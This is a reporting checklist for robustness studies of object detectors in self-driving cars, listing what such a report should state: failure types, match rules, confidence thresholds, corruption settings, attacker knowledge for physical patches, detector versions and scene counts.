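For readers to compare its numbers with those of another study, a robustness report should state at least:

- which failure it counts, such as a hidden, created, mislabelled or displaced object, or a wrong action by the car;
- the unit and denominator, with the number of successes and attempts as well as the percentage;
- the match rule, including the required overlap or distance, the accepted classes and the treatment of duplicate boxes;
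- the confidence threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the detector's clean precision and recall at that threshold;
- the clean score, the degraded score and, for physical attacks, the score with a blank or random pattern;
- the software and settings behind each corruption and severity level, the measured strength, the order of any combined corruptions, and a separate score for each corruption;
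- the attacker's knowledge of the tested model, the permitted size of the change, and the number of separately made patches;
- the exact version of the detector, including its code, trained weights and image size;
- the number of independent scenes, clips or drives, and an interval that allows for similar frames.

Readers could also recalculate detector-level scores with their own threshold and match rule if researchers published every predicted box, class and confidence before and after the change, along with the true boxes.
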